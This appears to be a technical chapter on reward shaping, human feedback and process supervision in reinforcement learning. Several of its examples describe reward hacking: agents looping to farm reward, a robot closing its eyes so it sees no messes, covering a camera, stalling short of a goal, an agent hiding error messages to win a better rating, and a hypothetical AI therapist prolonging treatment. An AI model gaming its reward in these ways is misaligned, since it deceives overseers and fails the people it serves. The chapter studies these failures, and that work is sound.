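on top of the base reward, which is whatever the agent was earning already. They proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of potential. (*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

To prove it, add up the extra rewards over the first $T$ steps of a run, with discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

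The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last. In a run that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

So the extra rewards change the return of every run from a given start by the same amount, no matter what the agent does. It follows that

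$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s),$$

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. A policy that was 2 points worse than the best one is still exactly 2 points worse, so the theorem protects nearly optimal policies too. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that every action also keeps its advantage.

### A loop between two rooms

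Suppose the two-room robot should learn to head for room B. The designer sets $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=1$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving from A to B then gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, and the round trip adds up to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose the designer just gives the robot 1 point for each move from A to B. A robot that goes back and forth forever collects this on every second step, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. If reaching the real goal is worth less than 5.26, the robot gets a higher return by walking between the rooms forever. The vacuum cleaner in the first section collected reward in the same way, by repeatedly dumping dirt and cleaning it up.

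Parr notes that people sometimes leave the factor $\gamma$ out of the formula. The moves would then earn rewards of 1 and −1, and each round trip would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 after discounting. This gain is small, but the robot can repeat the trip indefinitely.

Even a correct formula can give odd rewards for single steps. An agent that stays in B loses 0.1 points per step, because 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. If the potential is minus the distance to a goal, an agent far from the goal gets a small positive reward for standing still. Neither effect changes which policy is best, but learning algorithms respond to individual rewards long before they have good estimates of whole returns.

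### What no other bonus can promise

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference of potentials is the only change of this kind that is safe in every environment. For any other bonus, there is an environment in which it makes a worse policy look best.

Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 1 point for taking the north corridor to the kitchen and nothing for taking the equally long south corridor. The robot will learn to go north in a building where the south corridor is better by half a point, but the same bonus does no harm in a building with only one corridor. The converse therefore applies to designers who know nothing about the environment, and doesn't show that a particular bonus will fail in a particular environment. According to the course notes, the original proof makes a strong assumption about which transitions are possible,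 and Jenner and colleagues reached a similar converse in 2022 from weaker assumptions.

The effect of a flat bonus of 1 point per step depends on whether the agent can end the episode. In a run that never ends, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus adds 10 points to every policy's return, so their ranking stays the same. (It is equivalent to a potential of −10 everywhere.) But if the agent can end the episode, the bonus rewards it for putting off finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) raises this concern about step bonuses in rewards written by language models. Such rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour, because nothing forces them into the potential-based form.

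Harutyunyan and colleagues placed an agent in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner, and rewarded it directly for each move right or down. Its performance got worse with training because it learned to move in a loop instead of going to the goal. A similar bonus did much less damage in a task where the agent had to keep a pole balanced on a cart, because moving in a loop can keep the pole up.

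### When the episode ends

In the proof, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. In an episode that stops after a few steps, the term doesn't vanish, and it depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose the two-room robot starts in A and gets one move, and the base reward is half a point for staying. Moving to B would earn 0.9 in shaping, so the robot would move, even though staying earns more base reward.

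*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, wherever the agent is. The robot's last move then earns no shaping reward whether it stays or goes, so its choice depends only on the half point.

This rule can reward an agent for failing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested it on a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no base reward. Their potentials were negative and rose towards zero at the goal, so ending the episode anywhere raised the potential to zero. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal got about 0.5 points for stepping into the lava and only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

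Over a whole episode these amounts are equal, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet, and the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in lava during that period. The theorem covers only the policy that training should eventually reach, so a designer whose robot learns on a real staircase needs some other protection against falls during training.

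### A head start, good or bad

Many algorithms keep an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action and correct it after each step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner of this kind that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose estimates start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically.

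A potential therefore acts like an initial guess about how good each state is, which the agent gradually overwrites as it experiences the base reward. A good guess saves time, and the ideal guess is the value function $V^*$. But Wiewiora points out that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need exponentially many steps, in the size of the problem, to find the goal even once. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) likewise warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount, even though the best policy stays the same.

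Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the guess matters for an agent that sees only a small square of the grid around itself. They computed the potentials from the full map, so the shaping reward gave the agent information it couldn't see. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning on the lava grid. One based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, did no better than no shaping. In 20 runs with a plain bonus for getting closer and no penalty for retreating, no agent learned the task.

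The shortest-path potential didn't work reliably everywhere. In a version with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view, some agents using it got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still was the cause, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a small penalty. The loops remained, so the reward alone can't explain them.

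Results on harder problems are also mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with the potential-based kind on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them, so they need less tuning.

### Advice about actions

So far the potential has depended only on the state. Often, though, a designer knows something about actions ("brake before the corner") and would like to pay for those. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended the formula to cover this:

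$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

Here $a'$ is the agent's next action. The learned value of each action is now too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, which can differ between actions. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4, with potentials of 3 and 0. Their learned values are 2 and 4, so the agent would pick the wrong one. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to add the potentials back before it compares actions.

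Even then, potentials are an awkward way to give advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues imagine an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it, the reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the action.

One proposed method automatically converts any reward the designer writes for preferred actions into a shaping reward based on potentials. A second value function learns from the designer's reward with its sign flipped, and its latest estimates serve as the potentials. Once these estimates settle, the shaping reward matches the designer's reward on average. On the 20 × 20 grid, the advice that had trapped the agent in a loop now helped it learn faster.

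However, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that if all the potentials start at zero, there is nothing to add back. That is true only for the first action of a run. After that, the learned potentials are no longer zero and differ between actions, so the agent can settle on a worse policy. The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used only good advice.

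Behboudian and colleagues derived the missing correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. They suggest a simpler method, in which the advice biases the agent's choices at the start of training and the bias then fades to zero. This works for any advice because the agent finishes its training on the base reward alone.

### Potentials on beliefs and histories

An agent with limited sensors can use a potential defined on its belief state, which gives the shaping reward $F = \gamma\Phi(b') - \Phi(b)$. Forbes and colleagues credit this version to Eck and colleagues (2016). For example, an office robot could receive shaping rewards as it becomes more certain that each room is clean.

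Forbes and colleagues went further and allowed potentials that depend on everything the agent has done in training. They wanted to control exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and can distract it from its task. One of their methods gives these bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode, scaled up to undo the discounting. This requires that no bonus depend on the agent's later actions.

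These methods worked in small grid worlds but did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents struggle to find any without an exploration bonus. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), neither these methods nor the fading method beat an agent with an ordinary exploration bonus and no guarantee. The size of the penalties that cancel the bonus may be part of the reason. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a 1-point bonus after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000 points.

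The 2025 paper's own method keeps separate estimates of the base return and the return from bonuses. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse, rather than taking every bonus back. Bonuses can then add more to some policies than to others, as long as the best policies remain the best. The method did better than the ordinary bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

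It also preserves the best policies with rewards that can't be written as a difference of potentials. This doesn't contradict the converse result from Ng and colleagues, which covers bonuses that must preserve the best policies in an unknown environment. Here the bonus depends on what the agent has learned about its particular environment. But the proof uses the true values of actions, and a real agent has only estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when it most needs the bonus.

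### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to help learn a potential, and keeps revising it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives such revisions, provided that the potential subtracted when the robot leaves a state is the same one used when it entered. Suppose the robot enters room B when $\Phi(B)=1$ and receives 0.9. If the designer then lowers $\Phi(B)$ to 0.5, the robot must still lose 1 when it leaves. If it lost only 0.5, the round trip would be worth 0.45 after discounting.

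Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews these methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and separates adding to a task reward from replacing it. The invariance results apply directly only to additions. When designers replace the task reward with a learned one, as in RLHF, they have no guarantee about the original task unless they can show how the two rewards are related.

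### A faulty reward stays faulty

The sum in the proof is the same for every run, so the theorem holds whether the agent sees the full state or only a small part of it, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out. The potential doesn't have to be accurate either. Suppose an inspector reliably scores the office at the end of each week, and a cheap camera supplies the potential during the week. The robot can raise its potential by covering the camera, but over the week this adds nothing to its return. A designer can therefore use an untrustworthy measure of progress, as long as the base reward is sound.

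The theorem also holds when the base reward is flawed, so adding a potential-based reward cannot correct the flaw. The robot that loses points only for messes it sees will still do best by closing its eyes, whatever potential function is used.

To see this with numbers, take the earlier example: a room has a mess with probability 0.5, cleaning costs 2 points, and leaving a mess costs 10 if the robot sees it. The designer installs a hidden floor sensor for training and sets the potential to −10 when there is a mess and 0 when there isn't. There is no discounting. A robot that cleans up a mess goes from −10 to 0 and earns 10 extra points. A robot that shuts its eyes and leaves the mess stays at −10 until the episode ends. Its potential is then reset to zero, which earns it the same 10 points. Since half of all rooms have a mess, every plan gains 5 points on average:

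| Plan | Charge for messes seen | With the potential added | Same, but without the reset at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close eyes, do nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Close eyes, clean anyway | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Look, clean if there is a mess | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Look, do nothing | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The last column shows what happens if the designer breaks the rule about the end of the episode. Only robots that clean up a mess earn the extra points, so looking and cleaning becomes the best plan. But the extra points now reward a result that the sensor measures, which makes them a new outcome reward and no longer shaping. A designer with such a sensor could have penalized messes directly.

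A potential could still make the robot behave well for a while. If it works like an initial guess, it may steer an inexperienced robot towards real messes. The robot may then look properly trained until more training teaches it how much reward it can get by closing its eyes, which would make its behaviour worse.

Adding a potential also preserves errors that come from a fault in the overseer's view. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, the human overrated the agent that suppressed error messages, which put it 1 point ahead of the honest one. Any potential added to that reward leaves the gap at 1 point. Forbes and colleagues say their 2024 work mainly concerns cases where the true reward is precisely known and available. The guarantee is of little use in other cases.

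Rewarding progress alone can't make up for results that arrive too late to use in training, such as the floor polish that ruins the boards after two years. If the base reward is zero, every policy earns exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent has no reason to prefer a good polish to a bad one, or to polish the floor at all.

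## When judging one step at a time is enough

A potential can't change which policy is best for an agent that counts all its future rewards, but a good one can make that policy much easier to find. The ideal potential is $V^*$, the value function of the best policy. With it, an agent can act as well as possible by judging each action only by the next reward.

### The ideal potential

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$. With $\Phi = V^*$, its shaped reward is, on average,

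$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the reward for the action plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards, so they add up to $Q^*(s,a)$. The shaped reward is therefore the action's advantage under the optimal policy, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

The two-room robot earns one point per clean room per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. When it has just cleaned room A and room B is still dirty, the state is worth 19 points under the best policy.

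| Action | Points now | 0.9 × value of next state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to B | 1 | 18 | 1 + 18 − 19 = 0 |
| Suck again | 1 | 17.1 | 1 + 17.1 − 19 = −0.9 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 17.1 | 1 + 17.1 − 19 = −0.9 |

All three actions earn one point now, so a robot that looks one step ahead has no reason to go to B under the base reward alone, but it has one under the shaped reward. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training an action. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) describes the ideal potential as shortening this horizon to one.

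### Why a short horizon ends the guarantee

A designer who knew $V^*$ would already know how to do the job. In practice, the designer has an estimate, $\hat V$, which might come from an overseer's judgement or from watching an expert. Over $k$ steps, the shaped rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k\,\hat V(s_k) - \hat V(s_0).$$

The last term is the same whatever the agent does. The middle term depends on where the agent is after $k$ steps. The shaping theorem holds only because this term vanishes when the agent counts its whole future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for the final state is weighted at 90% for an agent that looks one step ahead, 59% for five steps and 0.5% for fifty.

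So a wrong estimate may slow down an agent with a long horizon, but it can change what an agent with a short horizon learns to do. In the earlier example of a weekly inspection with a cheap camera supplying the potential, covering the camera gained the robot nothing over the week. If only the next reward counts, covering it raises the estimate at once, and the charge that would cancel this gain comes too late to matter. (Some safety proposals shorten the horizon on purpose so that the overseer's judgement decides, but then the quality of that judgement matters a great deal.)

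### What a wrong estimate can cost

Sun and colleagues worked out how much return this can lose. Suppose $\hat V$ is off by $\varepsilon$ in every state. They proved that a one-step agent can fall short of the best policy by an amount on the order of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, while a $k$-step agent falls short by at most on the order of $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, these come to:

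| Steps the agent looks ahead | Loss, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 |

The constant in their proofs is 2, so the worst cases could be twice as bad.

The one-step result comes from a constructed example that amounts to choosing between two corridors at every step. One has no penalty, and the other deducts 1 point for each step spent in it. The penalty-free corridor is worth 0, and the penalty corridor is worth −1, because the agent can leave after losing 1 point. If the estimates are −0.51 for the penalty-free corridor and −0.49 for the penalty corridor, each is off by only 0.51, but they rank the penalty corridor higher. A one-step agent therefore chooses the penalty corridor every time and loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points.

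The agent chooses wrongly because the estimates rank the options in the wrong order. It would still choose correctly if both estimates were 100 points too high, or if each were off by less than 0.5. An overseer can therefore badly misjudge how well things are going and still judge actions well, as long as the errors are similar for all the options.

An agent that looks two steps ahead and replans after every move also avoids the mistake, because it counts the toll it would pay on arrival. It always plans to enter the toll corridor one step later, but never does. This shows a weakness in the $k$-step bound, whose proof assumes that a single fixed policy is best over the next $k$ steps from every state. No such policy exists here for two steps.

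Sun and colleagues also tested agents on simulated control tasks, estimating values from a trained agent's demonstrations. The one-step agent did well on average at driving an underpowered car up a hill. It learned very little on harder tasks, such as controlling a hopping robot, where the estimates were much less accurate. Good performance on those tasks required a horizon of about 20% to 30% of the full episode.

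### How people grade a dog

For many jobs, somebody's opinion is the only available estimate of how useful an action is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested what such opinions measure. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain squares. Participants learned that their dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and watched two runs at that level. In the third run, every dog behaved at the "alright" level, avoiding the forbidden squares but taking a detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

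People gave the first step of the detour an average score of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So whether they praised or blamed the same action depended on what the dog had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage over the learner's current policy, $A^\pi$. Suppose a dog can take three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the dog nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the dog has learned the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −5. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the dog adopts it. This would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, though they may also have been tired.

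People's marks don't match the advantage $A^\pi$ exactly. An action that the dog always takes should have an advantage of zero, but people who had seen only "alright" behaviour gave it the lowest average mark of the three groups. The experiment shows that people grade relative to what they expect from the learner, but not that their marks equal $A^\pi$.

This kind of feedback goes out of date. If an algorithm stores each mark as a permanent score for the action, a trainer who stops praising a mastered action can make the agent unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead uses each mark in place of a computed advantage to adjust the policy immediately, so a mark of zero changes nothing. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback is an advantage. They proposed a variant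 and proved that it converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

### Praise that adds up

People's marks can guide an agent well when it considers them one at a time, but fail when it adds them up. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) used marks from 19 people who had trained agents to drive the underpowered car up its hill. The study built a model to predict each person's marks, then trained new agents to maximise the discounted sum of the predicted marks.

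When $\gamma$ was 1, meaning all future marks counted fully, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted praise with $\gamma = 1$ than with $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and each was moving in a loop.

The trainers in the first experiment had worked with agents that looked only one step ahead, and might have given different marks to agents that planned further. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people each trained an agent in a small maze using one of five discount factors $\gamma$. The agents reached the goal less often as $\gamma$ rose. One trainer in the $\gamma = 0.9$ group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. In 35 of the 42 cases, the learned marks around at least one loop in the maze added up to a positive total.

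Knox and Stone blame the trainers' generosity. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, some even though their agents performed very badly. The other trainer gave equal amounts.

Suppose an overseer gives a robot 1 point for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. A robot that considers only its next mark goes straight to the goal. But a robot that counts all future marks can step forwards and backwards forever, because each round trip earns half a point and reaching the goal would stop it from earning more. If the overseer lowers both marks by 1 point, to 0 and −1.5, the first robot behaves the same because the difference between the marks is unchanged, but the second would now lose 1.5 points per round trip.

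True advantages under the best policy are like the second set of marks, since they never rise above zero and no loop can add up to a positive total. Human praise sets the zero point too low, so the scores come out too high. This doesn't affect an agent that only compares the actions available at the current step, but the error accumulates over a long horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that averages half a point per step has a discounted total of 50 points, and the reward for finishing may well be less than that.

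An agent that looks only one step ahead learns from the marks which actions are right, but not what the task is for. If someone blocks the usual route, the agent can't use the marks to work out another. In a follow-up, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) treated the task as continuing after the agent reached the goal, so that success no longer ended the praise. An agent with a long horizon could then learn successfully from human reward. The trouble returned when the agent concentrated its learning on states near its current position, as learners in large environments often must.

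### Mistaking advantage for reward

In the standard model behind RLHF, people comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones.

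In one example, the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal. Two clips each show two steps and a loss of 2 points, so the standard model predicts that people won't prefer either one. But one clip shows the best possible moves and the other has a regret of 4, so most people would surely prefer the first.

If people do judge by regret, an algorithm that treats their choices as evidence about reward will learn $A^*$ instead of the reward. This does no harm if it learns $A^*$ perfectly. $A^*$ is the same shaped reward that the ideal potential gives. Its highest value in every state is zero, so the best possible return is also zero, and an agent gets it by taking a zero-scoring action at every step. The discount factor doesn't matter, because there is never any future gain to discount.

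However, a learned approximation may have the wrong zero point. When people compare clips of equal length, their choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 0.1 to every score fits the data equally well. But that change may give a loop a positive total where it was zero or negative before. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will never finish if some loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as it can, even when the task is to keep going.

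Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step with one that maximised the sum of the scores. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop explanation correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

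One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, where every score should be zero. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero. Knox and colleagues also tried subtracting the best score in each state from all the scores there, which made the two agents behave identically. They don't recommend this subtraction in general, because it could change the best policy if people were judging by reward.

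They use the same idea to explain the success of RLHF in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers trained these models to maximise the score of each reply without counting the scores of later replies, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since a good conversation depends on more than its next reply, but it is correct if the scores are advantages. The explanation fits the chatbots' success but doesn't establish that people judge replies by regret.

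It also compares actions with the best behaviour, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues think people compare them with the learner's usual behaviour. Choosing the action with the highest mark is sensible in either case. If the marks are relative to the learner's current policy, this choice guarantees an improvement, but reaching the best policy may take several rounds of new marks.

### Means that become ends

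An overseer who can't easily see results may reward a promising situation instead of a useful action. A chess player, for instance, cares about keeping the queen only because it helps to win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding such a means as if it were an end can go badly wrong. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, presents the same argument.

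The main example has three states, which could describe an office robot. The robot usually waits for a job, earning nothing, and has a 1% chance of getting one at each step. When it gets one, it fills a bucket, losing 1 point, and on the next step it cleans a floor, earning 100 points. It then goes back to waiting. It can also stand holding the full bucket for any number of steps, losing 1 point per step.

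The robot does best by cleaning whenever it can. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the overseer thinks a full bucket is a good sign and rewards it with 5 points instead of −1. Cleaning properly then earns 1.03 points per step, but holding the full bucket forever earns 5 per step. The robot therefore stops cleaning, and its true reward falls to −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Any reward above 0.99 for the full bucket would have this effect, even though finishing the job still earns 100.

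Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward with value if, apart from its scale and zero point, it is a mixture of the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

Here $V^*$ measures value relative to the best average reward, without discounting. In the bucket example, a mixture with just over 2% value ($\beta \approx 0.02$) is enough to make the robot hold the bucket forever. Their theorem shows that for any fixed $\beta$, however small, the best policy under $\hat r$ has the worst possible true average reward if the final reward is large enough and the chance to start again is rare enough.

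Having a full bucket puts the robot 97 points ahead of where it was while waiting. Potential-based shaping would reward this gain once, when the robot filled the bucket, and take the reward back when it moved on. Rewarding the state gives the reward again at every step the robot stays in it. Using advantages as rewards also avoids this problem, since continuing to hold the bucket has an advantage of −1.97, while using it to clean has an advantage of zero.

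The confusion does serious damage when the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some useful state is easy to revisit but has a true reward well below average. If the robot always got its next job immediately, cleaning would earn 35 points per step under the faulty reward, and the robot would have no reason to stop at the bucket. If it couldn't keep holding the bucket, it would have nowhere to get stuck. And if holding the bucket were nearly as good as the average under the best policy, the robot would lose little reward by getting stuck.

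Reward learning can produce this confusion even when nobody decides to reward means. In Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure in the corner of a grid. Shown two clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure, real people would choose the one where it gets closer, but the standard model predicts that they won't care which they get. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same state and judge each move by where it leads, a standard algorithm with unlimited data learns the value function, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

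This seems to conflict with Knox and colleagues' finding that the algorithm learns advantages, which are safe if learned exactly. Much of the difference comes from what the learned reward can depend on. Knox and colleagues let it depend on both the state and the action, so it can record that moving towards the treasure was a good choice from a given square. When the reward depends only on the state, as in Marklund and colleagues' work, the credit for a good move goes to the square where the move ended, and the robot can collect that credit by staying there.

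The clearest practical case comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge was trained on a learned reward. It climbed the ladder that leads to a key, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The agent needed the key to complete the level, but completing the level would have ended the game and the rewards. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that is trained with a reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, which is a real step in treatment. But a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by moving on to longer ones.

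Marklund and colleagues expect developers to notice and fix a case like this, but think another intermediate goal might then take its place. The therapist case is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. The researchers also say their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. The two conditions are therefore more useful as warning signs than as a test for real systems.

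Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to model people's choices as if they judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The reward and the value are learned as separate functions, so the agent can train on the reward alone. But the separation has to be very accurate in environments that meet both conditions, since a 2% mixture was enough to leave the robot holding its bucket.

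## Grading the steps of a model's reasoning

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, so an overseer can judge each step separately. Process supervision means training on judgements of the steps, not only on the final result. People can't read every solution a model writes during training, so they label the steps in a sample of solutions. Developers then use those labels to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps in the rest.

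### From a solution to a score

Most developers treat each line as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first trained their model to put one step on each line. One of their problems concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator, and asks for the numerator. A faulty solution might go like this:

1. Let the numerator be $x$.
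2. The denominator is $3x - 7$.
3. So $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
4. So $5x = 6x - 7$.
5. So $x = 7$.

Line 4 should end in −14, which leads to the right answer, 14. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to succeed. Lines before the mistake count as correct, and the line containing it and all later lines count as incorrect. The first three lines of this solution are therefore labeled correct and the last two incorrect.

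Lightman and colleagues' labellers also stopped at the first bad step, but chose from three labels. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. *VersaPRM* (2025), which grades reasoning in several subjects, similarly counts a correct step as bad if checking it takes a lot of effort. Such labels depend on whether the overseer can follow a step, not only on whether it is right.

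The process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, and predicts the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a solution of $n$ steps:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

One step with a probability of 0.1 brings the score down to 0.1 or less. The product also penalises length, since 30 steps at 0.98 each give only 0.55.

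Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions a model writes, which leaves the model unchanged, or to reward the model in training. For training, Uesato and colleagues had the model generate 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. They treated each step as its own episode, so the optimisation horizon was one step.

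### School word problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained their process reward model on 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. In every row below, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and the method in the second column chose one.

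| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
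| Imitation, then rewards from answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding a model for right answers led to nearly as many right answers as training it to imitate human solutions, and needed much less human writing, but it left more faulty reasoning. In one faulty solution, the model was working out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It got the right answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

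Surprisingly, the grader trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on final answers only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

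The figures for faulty steps are noisy. The 3.5% in the table would be 0.5% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough. The data therefore don't show which of the last four methods produces the soundest reasoning.

### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, based on GPT-4, and harder problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They also collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. On 500 problems they had held back, the step-trained grader picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over the answer-trained grader at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained grader scored 72.9%,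 the answer-trained grader 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

These two graders had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. To correct for this, Lightman and colleagues used the large step-trained grader in place of human labellers and trained smaller graders on identical sets of solutions. Labels on steps still worked best, followed by the large grader's labels on whole solutions. Checking final answers worked worst, partly because it rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

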